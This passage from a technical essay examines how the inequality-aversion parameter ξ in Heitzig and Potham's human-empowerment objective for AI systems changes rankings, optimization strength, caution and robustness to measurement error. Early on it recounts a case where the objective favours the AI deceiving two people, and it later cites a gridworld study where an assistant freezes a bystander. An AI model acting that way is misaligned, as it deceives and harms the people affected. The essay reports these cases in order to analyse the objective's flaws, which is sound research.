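How often the test gives an answer depends on the choices a system faces. Suppose we draw two people's bits under each of two actions at random from an exponential distribution, in which low values are common and high ones rare. The minimum and the total then favor different actions in exactly a quarter of cases, so ξ is irrelevant in the other three quarters. The test gives an answer less often for real choices, because a system with many possible actions first discards every action that another dominates. If several actions remain for the same two people, the minimum and the total disagree about them.

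The result also depends on measuring power in bits. 5 and 3 bits correspond to 32 and 8 options, a total of 40, while 6 and 1 bits correspond to 64 and 2 options, a total of 66. Someone who ranks by the total number of options therefore prefers 6 and 1. Applying Atkinson's form to option counts ranks 5 and 3 bits higher only if ε is above about 0.71. Heitzig and Potham's axioms require ε to be above 1, so 5 and 3 bits rank higher for every value they allow.

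An action that the AI system prefers at every value of ξ isn't always a good one. Heitzig and Potham describe a game in which two people each have one goal and can either cooperate or defect. If each knows what the other will do, one cooperates and the other defects. The defector then attains their goal for certain, and the cooperator with probability 1/3. If the AI system makes each falsely believe that the other will defect, both cooperate, and each attains their goal with probability 3/4.

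At ζ = 2, honesty gives the two people 0 and −3.17 bits, and deception gives them −0.83 each. Deception has both the higher minimum and the higher total, so the AI system prefers it at every ξ above 0. A designer can't prevent the lie by adjusting ξ. Heitzig and Potham suggest a separate penalty for the difference between what people believe about one another and how they behave.

### Three actions and two switching points

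Suppose an AI system can choose among three actions that affect two people. Action A leaves them with 10 and 1 bits of power, B with 6 and 3, and C with 4 and 4. The totals are 11, 9 and 8 bits, and the minimums are 1, 3 and 4, so each step from A to C reduces total power but gives the weaker person more.

Actions with a smaller sum of 2^(−ξI) rank higher. If t = 2^(−ξ), B and C tie when t⁶ + t³ = 2t⁴, and dividing by t³ gives t³ − 2t + 1 = 0. One solution is t = 1, or ξ = 0, where all the actions tie. The only other solution between 0 and 1 is t = 0.618, or ξ = 0.69. The same method gives a tie between A and B at ξ = 0.17. So A is best below about 0.17, B is best between 0.17 and 0.69, and C is best at every higher value.

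The table gives the equally distributed equivalent of each action in bits.

| ξ | A: 10 and 1 bits | B: 6 and 3 bits | C: 4 and 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.81 | 4.42 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 2.88 | 4.13 | 4 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 3.83 | 4 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 3.33 | 4 |

Two designers who favor 1 and 3 have nothing to argue about here, because both get C. Designers who favor 0.5 and 1 do. Their disagreement looks small in the table, where B and C are never more than 0.17 bits apart at those two values. But the two people affected would see a much larger difference, since going from B to C costs the stronger one two bits and gives the weaker one a bit. Near a switching point the scores are always close, even when the outcomes are not. (The system only favors better-scoring actions and doesn't always take the best one, so its behavior changes more gradually there than its ranking.)

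The switching points also depend on power that the decision doesn't affect, so we can't work them out from the decision alone. Suppose the person who gets 10 bits under A also has 5 bits that none of the three actions affects. The two people then have 15 and 1 bits under A, 11 and 3 under B, and 9 and 4 under C. The switching points fall from 0.17 and 0.69 to about 0.09 and 0.15, so a designer who set ξ to 0.5 now gets C instead of B.

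With three people, raising ξ can reverse the system's preference and then reverse it back. Suppose one action gives them 2, 2 and 9 bits of power and another gives them 1, 5 and 6. The system prefers the first action below about 0.21, because its total is higher. It prefers the second from there to about 0.77, because the middle person has 5 bits instead of 2. Above 0.77 it prefers the first again, because the weakest person has 2 bits instead of 1. A developer who tested the system only at 0.1 and 1 would see the same action both times and miss the change in between.

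Suppose the stronger person is d bits ahead, and an action takes a small fraction of a bit from the weaker person and gives the stronger one R times as much. For small changes, each bit counts 2^(ξd) times as much for the weaker person, so the action is an improvement only if R is above 2^(ξd). Two values of ξ therefore lead to different choices when R falls between their thresholds. The table applies this rule to designers who favor ξ = 0.9 and ξ = 3.

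| Gap between the two people | Both values reject the action if R is below | Both accept it if R is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 bits | 1.06 | 1.23 |
| 1 bit | 1.9 | 8 |
| 3 bits | 6.5 | 512 |
| 10 bits | 512 | about 1.1 billion |

When two people are nearly equal, a designer who chooses 0.9 and one who chooses 3 disagree only about a narrow range of actions. When one person is 10 bits ahead, both designers reject any action that gives the stronger person less than 512 times what the weaker one loses, and few actions are likely to reach that ratio. The choice between 0.9 and 3 probably matters most for gaps of a few bits.

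### Dividing a resource

An AI system that hands out money, equipment or training can choose from a range of divisions. In Heitzig and Potham's example with two people, where m units give a person f(m) bits of power, equal shares dominate every other division if f is a straight line or flattens out. So ξ matters only if f curves upwards, meaning each further unit adds more bits than the one before.

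Equal shares are then a local optimum, meaning that no small shift improves the score, under this condition:

- ξ × ln 2 > f″ / (f′)²

f′ is the slope of f at the equal share, and f″ is its curvature there. If f curves upwards, a small shift gives one person more bits than it takes from the other, and f″ measures this net gain. But the shift also makes the two people unequal, which lowers the score in proportion to ξ and to the square of the slope. Equal shares score higher than slightly unequal ones if the second effect is larger.

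Suppose the resource is two years of training and f(m) = m², so one year gives a person 1 bit and two years give 4 bits. When each person gets one year, the slope and curvature of f are both 2. The right-hand side of the condition is then 2/4 = 0.5, so equal shares are a local optimum if ξ is above 0.5/0.69, or about 0.72.

The condition applies only to small shifts. If the system gives both years to one person, the two people have 4 and 0 bits instead of 1 each, and this ranks higher as long as ξ is below about 0.88. The threshold is the same as in the meeting-room case, where the choice was between 5 and 1 bits or 2 bits each. Those options give everyone one bit more than the options here, and adding the same number of bits to everyone never changes a ranking.

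At ξ = 0.87 one person should get everything, and at 0.89 they should share equally. No division in between, such as a year and a half for one person and half a year for the other, is best at any ξ. Between 0.72 and 0.88, the result could depend on how the system searches. If it starts from equal shares and tries only small changes, it will stay there even though giving everything to one person would score higher.

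The system's choice depends on the amount to be divided as well as on ξ. With one year of training instead of two, the system can either give one person 1 bit and the other 0, or give each person 0.25 bits. The differences in bits are a quarter as large as with two years, so the ξ at which the system switches to equal sharing is four times as high, at about 3.5. At ξ = 1, the system would share two years equally but give a single year to one person.

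The jump disappears if the first bit of training is especially valuable. Heitzig and Potham add a small logarithmic term to f and find that at ξ = 1 the system gives about 14 percent of a single unit to one person and the rest to the other. Both people get some because the logarithm falls without limit near zero. The table extends their two examples to other values of ξ.

| ξ | Best division if f(m) = m² | Best division if f(m) = m² + 0.1 ln m |
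|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | everything to one person | 9% and 91% |
| 1 | everything to one person | 14% and 86% |
| 1.5 | everything to one person | 30% and 70% |
| 2 | everything to one person | equal |
| 4 | equal | equal |

As ξ rises, the weaker person's share in the right-hand column grows steadily and reaches one half at about ξ = 1.6, but in the left-hand column it stays at zero until it jumps to one half at about ξ = 3.5. A slight change in the assumed effect of a resource can therefore matter more than doubling ξ.

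Which shape is realistic depends on the resource. Heitzig and Potham also build a small model of money. The world has yes-or-no features, and somebody decides each one by tossing a coin unless paid one unit to decide it a particular way. A person's goals specify some of the features.

With four features and ζ = 2, a person has 0.53 bits with no money, 2.53 with one unit and 3.47 with two. If the system has two units to divide between two people, equal shares give them 2.53 bits each, or 5.05 in total, while giving both units to one person leaves 3.47 and 0.53, or 4 in total. Equal shares produce both a higher total and less inequality, so the system prefers them for every ξ above 0. Heitzig and Potham report that equal shares remain best in this model for any even number of units up to the number of features, and under several ways of weighting some goals more than others.

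### How much total power a more equal choice costs

In all these examples, both people are equally good at turning the resource into power. If one person is better at it, distributing power equally reduces total power even when f is a straight line. Operations researchers call the share of the total lost by choosing a fairer distribution the "price of fairness".

Suppose an assistant has 12 hours to help two people who both start with 0 bits of power. Each hour spent on the first person adds 2 bits to that person's power, and each hour spent on the second adds 1 bit. To maximize the total, the assistant would spend all its time on the first person, who would end up with 24 bits.

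At the best division for a given ξ, another hour must be worth the same whoever gets it. The first person gains twice as many bits from it, so the second person's weight per bit must be twice as large. A person's weight falls by a factor of 2^ξ with each bit they have, so the first person must be 1/ξ bits ahead.

| ξ | First person | Second person | Total | Loss compared with 24 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
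| close to 0 | 24 | 0 | 24 | 0% |
| 0.05 | 21.3 | 1.3 | 22.7 | 6% |
| 0.1 | 14.7 | 4.7 | 19.3 | 19% |
| 0.5 | 9.3 | 7.3 | 16.7 | 31% |
| 1 | 8.7 | 7.7 | 16.3 | 32% |
| 3 | 8.2 | 7.9 | 16.1 | 33% |
| very large | 8 | 8 | 16 | 33% |

At ξ = 0.5, the total has already fallen by 31 percent, and going all the way to the minimum lowers it by only another 3 percentage points. Here, raising ξ from 1 to 3 shifts less than a quarter of an hour from the first person to the second.

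Making the two people equal reduces the total more when one of them is much harder to help. If an hour gave the first person 10 bits instead of 2, the total could be 120 bits, and equalizing would reduce it to about 22. A critic could reasonably call that wasteful. A defender of a high ξ could reply that the second person would otherwise get nothing because of a disadvantage they may not have chosen.

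If the system can't divide its effort and has to choose between separate actions, there is no limit to how much total power it may give up for a more equal distribution. At ξ = 1, it prefers giving two people 2 bits each to giving one person 1 bit and the other 1,000, a loss of 997 of 1,001 bits. The size of the loss also depends on whether power is measured in bits or options. Going from A to C in the earlier example gives up 3 of 11 bits, or 27 percent, but 994 of 1,026 options, or 97 percent.

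### Small sets of policies

Real systems make long sequences of decisions, so nobody can calculate all their switching points by hand. Researchers can instead look for a few policies, or rules for choosing actions, that together cover every value of the parameter. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) do this in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* for reinforcement learning, where a system learns a policy from rewards. Each person affected has a separate reward function, and a generalized mean combines the results, with an exponent p that can take any value from minus infinity to 1.

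A set of policies is an α-approximate portfolio if, for every p, at least one policy in the set achieves at least a fraction α of the best possible score. When scores are computed from option counts, a portfolio with α = 0.5 contains, for every p, a policy whose equally distributed equivalent is within one bit of the best.

For example, for every ξ above 0, action B is at most one bit below the best action. Over the same range, at least one of A and C is within about a third of a bit of the best, even though neither is the best when ξ is between 0.17 and 0.69. A designer willing to accept that shortfall could ask people to choose between A and C without mentioning ξ.

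The algorithm that Kim and colleagues propose builds a portfolio from the most equality-minded end:

1. Start with the policy that is best at p = −ln n / ln(1/α), where n is the number of people. This policy is good enough for every lower p, because the generalized mean is already so close to the minimum.
2. Search for a higher p up to which this policy is still good enough.
3. Add the policy that is best at that p, and repeat until the portfolio covers every p up to 1.

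The second step can check a whole interval of p values by comparing two scores, because a generalized mean never falls when p rises. If the policy's score at the lower end is at least α times the best possible score at the upper end, the policy is good enough throughout the interval.

For option counts, p is −ξ, so the first step gives the highest ξ worth considering. At α = 0.5, the starting point is ξ = log₂ n, which is 3 for a team of eight and about 33 for all of humanity. These values also protect a person's last choice from everyone else when all have 1 bit. For the team, the policy that is best at ξ = 3 is within one bit of the best at every higher ξ and under the minimum. However, one bit may separate having a choice from having none, so a cautious designer would want a larger α. Allowing only half a bit doubles the starting value for the team to 6.

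Kim and colleagues prove that the portfolio contains at most on the order of ln κ / ln(1/α) policies, where κ is the ratio of the largest possible reward to the smallest. Each new policy becomes necessary only after the best possible score has risen by a certain factor, and the score can't rise by more than a factor of κ in total. The limit doesn't depend on the number of people. The same reasoning gives a limit on the order of 20 policies for a single choice where everyone has between 0 and 20 bits and a shortfall of one bit is acceptable.

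The portfolios in Kim and colleagues' experiments are small. In one example, a health organization with a limited budget must decide which members of its program to contact. Three policies cover every p at α = 0.6, a weak guarantee that allows a policy to fall 40 percent short of the best score. The three policies benefit different age groups and levels of education. Kim and colleagues also warn that small changes in p can lead to very different policies.

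Some problems need many solutions. *Provably Small Portfolios for Multiobjective Optimization with Application to Subsidized Facility Location* (2025) considers where to build facilities for different groups of clients, using a family of scores that ranges from the total distance to the longest distance. It constructs cases that need about log₂ₐ t solutions, where t is the number of groups and a is the acceptable ratio between a solution's score and the lowest possible score. Each of these solutions is the best on some score in the family, and all the others are worse on that score by more than the factor a. With a million groups and a factor of 2, about ten solutions are needed. But these are worst cases, and the number grows slowly, since a thousand times as many groups would add only about five.

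A portfolio makes the choice among its policies easier to understand, but doesn't settle it. Voters who can't say whether ξ should be 0.5 or 1 could compare what three policies would do for each group. Building a portfolio for Heitzig and Potham's system would take more work. Kim and colleagues add up each person's rewards over the whole period before comparing people, while Heitzig and Potham compare people at each moment first, so the guarantee doesn't carry over directly.

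### What experiments have tested

No experiment has yet varied ξ and recorded what changes. The gridworld study by Yang and colleagues comes closest, because it compares different objectives in the same layouts. The bystander lost influence in 27 to 96 percent of layouts, but that overall range doesn't show the pattern in the results. Each row of the table covers 100 layouts.

| What the assistant can do | Objective: increase the user's influence | Objective: infer and serve the user's goal |
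|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives differ significantly only in the last two rows, where the assistant is most capable. Yang and colleagues suggest that a goal-serving assistant treats the bystander's movements as noise and freezes the bystander to remove that noise. An assistant that increases the user's influence has less reason to freeze the bystander, because it calculates that influence by assuming the bystander moves at random. If the same pattern holds for ξ, its value will matter more as systems become more capable, but this is a guess from toy grids.

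Neither objective in the table gives the bystander any weight, so we can't use the results to determine how much weight is right. In one layout, the bystander starts trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant leaves the box there because moving it would never help the user. If moving it did the user no harm, every ξ above 0 would favor moving it. Freezing the bystander for the user's benefit helps one person and hurts the other, so the preferred action in that case could depend on how strong the aversion is.

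Yang and colleagues tested only one joint objective, the equally weighted sum of the two people's influence, and they tested it in a separate set of 110 layouts. They measure influence as an amount of information, which can be expressed in bits, so this objective is similar to ranking by the sum of bits, the limit that Heitzig and Potham's aggregate approaches as ξ goes to 0. Yang and colleagues didn't test any score that gives the weaker person more weight, so we can't infer from their results what a ξ of 1 would have done.

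Testing three values of ξ in 110 layouts would take about 16 and a half hours on a single graphics card, since training one assistant with one objective in one layout took them about three minutes. But the grids may be too small to show much. Their estimate of influence compares the effects of a person's first move and lets everyone move at random afterwards, so it can't exceed the logarithm of the number of moves, which is 2.3 bits for five possible moves. Gaps between people would therefore be small, and many values of ξ would probably lead to the same action.

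The learning experiment in the 2025 version of Heitzig and Potham's work used ξ = 1 and only one human. With one human, aggregate power is ξ times that person's bits, so at any one moment every ξ above 0 ranks outcomes the same way. In the 2026 version, Heitzig and Potham leave the effects of the parameters to future research.

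## What else changes in the AI system when the parameter is raised?

Although ξ can't change how outcomes rank at one moment for a lone person, it makes a large difference to how the system treats that person, because aggregate power P goes through further steps before it determines what the AI system does. Heitzig and Potham first combine P over time and over uncertain events into long-term power L, and then turn L into probabilities of actions:

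- long-term power: L = −log₂ E[(Σ γ^k × 2^(−ηP))^ρ]
- score of an action: Q = −log₂ E[2^(−L)]
- policy: the probability of an action is proportional to 2^(βQ)

The sum in L runs over all future moments, and the discount factor γ, slightly below 1, reduces the weight of a moment k steps away. E is an average over everything that might happen. η (eta) sets the aversion to fluctuation over time, and a higher η gives more weight to moments when P is low. Similarly, a higher ρ (rho, unrelated to the ρ of the S-Gini) gives more weight to unlucky courses of events. Q averages over the states an action may lead to, and β sets how strongly the system favors actions with a higher Q. At β = 0 the system chooses at random, and as β grows it gets closer to always choosing the action with the highest Q.

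### Stronger optimization

Suppose there is one person and a single step, and each action leads to a known final state. Then P = ξI, and the sum in L has only one term, so L = ηρP = ηρξI. If η = ρ = 1, an action's probability is proportional to 2^(βξI), so an action for which I is one bit higher is 2^(βξ) times as likely. At β = 1, it is twice as likely if ξ is 1 and 32 times as likely if ξ is 5.

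With only one person, there can be no inequality, but raising ξ from 1 to 5 still has the same effect as raising β from 1 to 5. The same holds for any number of people who always have equal power. In the gridworld experiment, Heitzig and Potham used ξ = 1, η = 1.1 and β = 5. With those values, an action that adds one lasting bit of power would be about 45 times as likely as one that adds none. At ξ = 3, it would be about 93,000 times as likely.

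Raising ξ to protect the people with the least power also weakens a safeguard against errors in the system's model and its metric of power. Heitzig and Potham keep β finite because the model may be wrong and the metric almost certainly misses some aspects of power, which full maximization could drive to undesirable states. Suppose the system has five actions. Four leave a person with 2 bits of power, and the fifth appears to leave them with 3 only because the model is wrong. At β = 1, the system takes the fifth action 33 percent of the time if ξ is 1 and 89 percent of the time if ξ is 5.

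But protection of the weak also depends on strong optimization. Suppose two people have 1 bit of power each, and an action would take away one person's last choice and raise the other to 5 bits. At ξ = 1, the ranking never permits such a trade, but it places the action only slightly below leaving things alone. A system that follows the ranking loosely would therefore still take the action often, 49 percent of the time with β = 1 and 46 percent with β = 5. At ξ = 5 and β = 1, the figure falls to 6 percent.

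### More caution, and less tolerance for bad periods

The second side effect concerns risk. Behind the veil of ignorance, a coin toss between no choice and unlimited options was as good as 1/ξ bits for certain. At η = ρ = 1, the system values a real coin toss for one person in the same way, so at ξ = 5 the toss is worth only a fifth of a bit. (With other settings it is worth 1/(ηρξ) bits.)

Less extreme gambles show the same effect. If a person can have 2 bits for certain or toss a coin between 1 and 4, the toss gives more bits on average, but the system refuses it at any ξ above about 0.69. It also refuses when a single toss would leave everyone in a town with 1 bit or everyone with 4. Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, objects that inequality-averse sums in general make a planner more cautious than the people affected, even when everyone ends up equal whatever happens.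 He asks how a concern for inequality could justify such paternalism.

One answer is that a whole town's bad luck is a catastrophe, which deserves extra caution. Fleurbaey replies that this intuition comes from worrying about later generations, who should already be included in the calculation. A designer could also answer that some caution about bits is right because people value their first bits more than later ones. That may be true, but it concerns what power is worth to one person and is no reason for caution to rise with inequality aversion.

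The third side effect is a stronger aversion to fluctuations in a person's power over time. For one person, the sum in L adds up 2^(−ηξI) over time, so the product ηξ sets the strength of this aversion. Suppose someone can have 3 bits in each of twelve months, or 4 bits in eleven months and no choice in the last. Leaving discounting aside, the system prefers the steady year if ηξ is above about 0.86. Above about 1.2, it would prefer the steady year however much power the person had in the other eleven months.

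(A pause after which the person is certain to get their options back barely registers as a bad period, since individual power already includes goals attained later. With a discount factor of 0.99 and ζ = 2, waiting one step costs 0.03 bits.)

The table shows all three effects for one person, with β, η and ρ all equal to 1.

| ξ | How much likelier one more bit makes an action | Certain power that is as good as the coin toss | Steady power above which nothing makes up for one month in twelve without a choice |
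|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.07 times | 10 bits | 36 bits |
| 1 | 2 times | 1 bit | 3.6 bits |
| 3 | 8 times | 0.33 bits | 1.2 bits |
| 5 | 32 times | 0.2 bits | 0.7 bits |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 0.1 bits | 0.4 bits |

An experiment that varied only ξ would therefore change four things at once. If the system treated weak people better at ξ = 5, the reason could be greater aversion to inequality, stronger optimization, or greater caution.

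### Dividing P by ξ

The simplest way to separate these roles is to replace P with P/ξ. Heitzig and Potham's axioms allow this because they determine P only up to a constant positive factor. Heitzig and Potham set that factor to 1 to get bits as the unit, but a lone person's P equals their bits at every ξ only if the factor is 1/ξ. With that factor, one more bit makes an action 2^(βηρ) times as likely, the coin toss is worth 1/(ηρ) bits, and η alone sets the aversion to fluctuation.

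For a fixed population, dividing by ξ doesn't change how P ranks distributions at one moment, and at ξ = 1 it changes nothing. It also makes no new behavior possible. L contains P only in the product ηP, so a designer who keeps the original formula and divides η by ξ gets the same system. The division only keeps a change in one parameter from also acting as a change in the others.

A theoretical argument also supports it. Fleurbaey proves that a planner must maximize the expected value of the equally distributed equivalent if the planner's ranking of risky prospects meets three conditions. A prospect that turns out better than another whatever happens must rank higher. If everyone always ends up equal, the ranking must follow people's expected benefit. If there is no risk, a gain for everyone must be an improvement. Apart from a constant, P/ξ is the equally distributed equivalent in bits.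 With η = 1 and ρ close to 0, the rescaled L ranks one-step choices almost exactly as Fleurbaey's rule does.

Rescaling also makes the system sensitive to whether people's outcomes are correlated. In the original formula with η = ρ = 1, a coin toss that gives two people either 4 bits each or none each scores the same as a toss that decides which of them gets 4 bits and which gets none. After rescaling, the system prefers the first toss at any ξ above 1, because the two people end up equal.

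The drawback is weaker protection of a person's last choice. In the earlier case, two people have two options each, and an action would permanently give one of them an enormous number of options but might take away the other's last choice. With η = ρ = 1, the system takes the action if the probability of that loss is below the value in the table.

| ξ | Original formula | P divided by ξ |
|---|---|---|
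| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 14% | 26% |
| 5 | 3.2% | 15% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 7.2% |

The system also follows its ranking more loosely. In the earlier case where one of two people with 1 bit each would lose their last choice, the probability that it takes the harmful action at ξ = 5 and β = 1 rises from 6 to 36 percent. A designer can restore the protection by raising η, ρ or β, but must then openly defend the extra caution or stronger optimization.

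Raising the parameter can also make a decision depend on people it doesn't affect. Fleurbaey mentions this as a practical drawback of his own rule, because it makes it hard to evaluate one group's interests separately. In the original formula with η = ρ = 1, this doesn't happen in one-step choices, even under risk, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Suppose a person can have either 2 bits for certain or a coin toss between 1.5 and 4 bits. At ξ = 5, the rescaled system chooses the toss if that person is alone, but chooses the certain 2 bits if there is also somebody with no choice at all, whom neither option affects.

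### Errors in measuring power

So far we have assumed that the system has exact values for everyone's power. In practice it would have to estimate them, and a high ξ makes the score depend mostly on the people with the lowest estimates, whether or not they really have the least power.

Suppose ten people have 3 bits of power each, and the system measures this correctly. Another action would give all ten 4 bits, but the system underestimates five of them by 1.5 bits and overestimates the other five by the same amount. Its estimates are therefore 2.5 bits for five people and 5.5 for the rest. These errors cancel out in the average, but they still lower the action's score because the system treats them as inequality.

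| ξ | Apparent equally distributed equivalent when everyone really has 4 bits |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.92 bits |
| 1 | 3.33 bits |
| 3 | 2.83 bits |
| 10 | 2.60 bits |

When ξ is above about 1.95, the equivalent is below 3 bits, so the system judges that doubling everyone's options makes things worse. Dividing P by ξ doesn't help, because the errors occur before the division.

Errors about individuals also misdirect help. If ten people are equally powerful but the system underestimates one person's power by one bit, it values a small gain for that person 2^ξ times as much as the same gain for anyone else. At ξ = 5, it would choose to give that person 0.01 bits over giving each of the other nine 0.03 bits.

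Such errors are likely, since individual power depends on a model of how people behave. In their 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham list what that model must get right, including how often people act from habit, how reliably they choose what serves their goals, and what they expect of others. Suppose two people have 16 options each and both find the one they want 90 percent of the time, but the model puts the second person's success rate at 60 percent. At ζ = 2, they appear to have 3.7 and 2.5 bits of power. Each bit then gets 2.25 times as much weight for the second person as for the first at ξ = 1, and 58 times as much at ξ = 5. People whose habits are modeled poorly could look helpless merely because their predicted success rates are too low.

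Overestimating a weak person's power is worse for that person than underestimating it. If the system overestimates it by 2 bits, their weight per bit falls to a quarter of what it should be at ξ = 1 and to about a thousandth at ξ = 5. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce convenient but inaccurate models, especially of human behavior, which they describe as a kind of "wishful thinking". A high ξ increases this risk, because an error about one person is enough to raise P substantially. If nine people have 3 bits and one has none, then at ξ = 5 no real gain to the nine can raise P by more than 0.0004, while wrongly crediting the tenth person with 3 bits raises it by almost 12.

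In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained simulated agents to seek situations in which they have many skills available. They estimated an agent's influence on the future with a lower bound, which falls further below the true value when the agent has learned its skills less well. A similar estimate of human power would probably understate the power of people in situations the system had rarely encountered.

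Their results also depend on which variables they count. In a survival game, they counted only control over the agent's inventory, because counting control over health would have rewarded the ability to make oneself less healthy. Anyone measuring human power similarly has to decide which outcomes count as goals.

Raising ξ also makes sampling less reliable. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham hoped to estimate the sum over people from random samples. Suppose that, in a population of a million, one person has 0 bits of power and everyone else has 10. At ξ = 1, that person contributes about 0.1 percent of the sum, so missing them barely changes the estimate. At ξ = 5, they contribute nearly all of it. A random sample of a thousand people would miss them 99.9 percent of the time, and the system would estimate P at about 30 instead of 0.

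A designer could reduce random errors by moving each person's estimated power towards the average for similar people. But this would also make people who have no choice look more powerful than they are, which would weaken the protection a high ξ is meant to give them.

### Who is on the list

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge in both versions of their work that it may be unclear who counts as human when the approach is used on a very large scale. Deciding whom to count matters more when ξ is higher. Suppose ten people have 3 bits each, and the designer has to decide whether to include a patient in an irreversible coma, who has 0 bits. If the patient is included, their term makes up 44 percent of the sum at ξ = 1 and 99.97 percent at ξ = 5.

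Since the system can't help the patient, including them doesn't change how it ranks its actions, but it weakens its preference for the better ones. Suppose an action would give each of the other ten people one more bit, with β = η = ρ = 1. At ξ = 5, that action is 32 times as likely as doing nothing if the patient is left out, but only 1.0003 times as likely if the patient is included, so the system is almost as likely to do nothing as to help the ten people. At ξ = 1, including the patient lowers the ratio only from 2 to 1.38.

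Heitzig and Potham's independence axiom doesn't prevent this because it concerns only rankings. Restoring the ratio of 32 to 1 would require a β of about 12,000, which would make the system an extreme optimizer in any choice where the patient's term no longer dominates. Leaving the patient off the list solves the problem, but the same calculation applies to anyone who has no choice and whom the system can't help, including people who clearly belong on the list.

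### Fair chances and fair outcomes

The order in which the formula combines people and uncertain events raises an older question about fairness. Peter Diamond made the classic objection in a comment on Harsanyi's utilitarianism, *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (Diamond 1967). If two people have an equal claim to something only one can have, tossing a coin seems better than simply giving it to one of them.

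An AI system might have to choose between giving Ann 4 bits of power while Bob has none, and tossing a coin to decide which of them gets the 4 bits. If the toss takes effect immediately, both choices have the same L, because one person ends up with 4 bits and the other with none either way, and L doesn't depend on which person is which. Raising ξ makes both choices score worse by the same amount, so it doesn't give the system a reason to prefer the toss.

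In *Fairness and risk attitudes*, Bradley and Stefánsson (2023) trace the conflict to a principle called State Dominance, which implies that two alternatives are equally good if they lead to equally good outcomes however the world turns out. Someone who thinks it is better to draw lots between two equally needy patients for a donated kidney than to just pick one has to either reject this principle or describe the outcomes differently.

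Heitzig and Potham's system gives some weight to fair chances, because individual power includes the chance of attaining a goal later. Both people's chances therefore count while a draw is pending. In the earlier case of two people competing for one place on a course, an open draw scored better than giving the place to one of them only if ξ was above about 2.25. Above that value, every step of waiting also scores better than every step after the draw, so the system has a reason to postpone the draw for a while. This is an odd way to value fair chances, because the benefit depends on how long people wait for the result.

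Bradley and Stefánsson show that a planner's preference for the lottery depends on how risk affects what is good for each person and how averse the planner is to inequality. In Heitzig and Potham's measure, ζ represents the first factor and ξ the second. Bradley and Stefánsson consider the possibility that a 50 percent chance of a kidney is worth more than half as much to a patient as a certain kidney. When ζ is above 1, Heitzig and Potham's measure instead counts a 50 percent chance as less than half an option.

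The philosopher John Broome replies to Diamond that having had a fair chance is part of the outcome. Losing a fair draw is then better than being passed over, so the two alternatives no longer lead to equally good results. Bradley and Stefánsson see some truth in this, but point out that it doesn't tell us exactly how to redescribe the outcomes or whether we can do so without contradiction. The designer of an AI system would have to decide what a fair chance is and how much it is worth.

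Another response is to assess each person's prospects before comparing people. In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham describe a version in which the system first computes each person's long-term power, including risk, and then combines the results using ξ. With η = ρ = 1, the toss gives Ann and Bob about 0.91 bits each, and it ranks above giving one of them 4 bits and the other 0 at any ξ above 1. Heitzig and Potham prefer combining across people first, mainly for practical reasons. For example, that order provides a measure of everyone's present power that a learning algorithm can use as a reward.

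Fleurbaey gives an example that counts against looking at prospects first. Suppose a change in the climate will either help people at high latitudes and harm people at low latitudes, or do the reverse, and nobody knows which. Both outcomes are far more unequal and much worse than no change. But if nobody's expected wellbeing falls, a planner who applies inequality aversion only to expected wellbeing will consider the change harmless, even though they are certain to regret it once the outcome is known.

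Such a planner may also never hand over the prize, because once Ann wins the toss, another toss would make the chances equal again. Fleurbaey cites the economists Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal, who answer that the planner can take the past into account, so one toss is enough. An AI system could do this only if its description of the present recorded that a fair draw had already happened.
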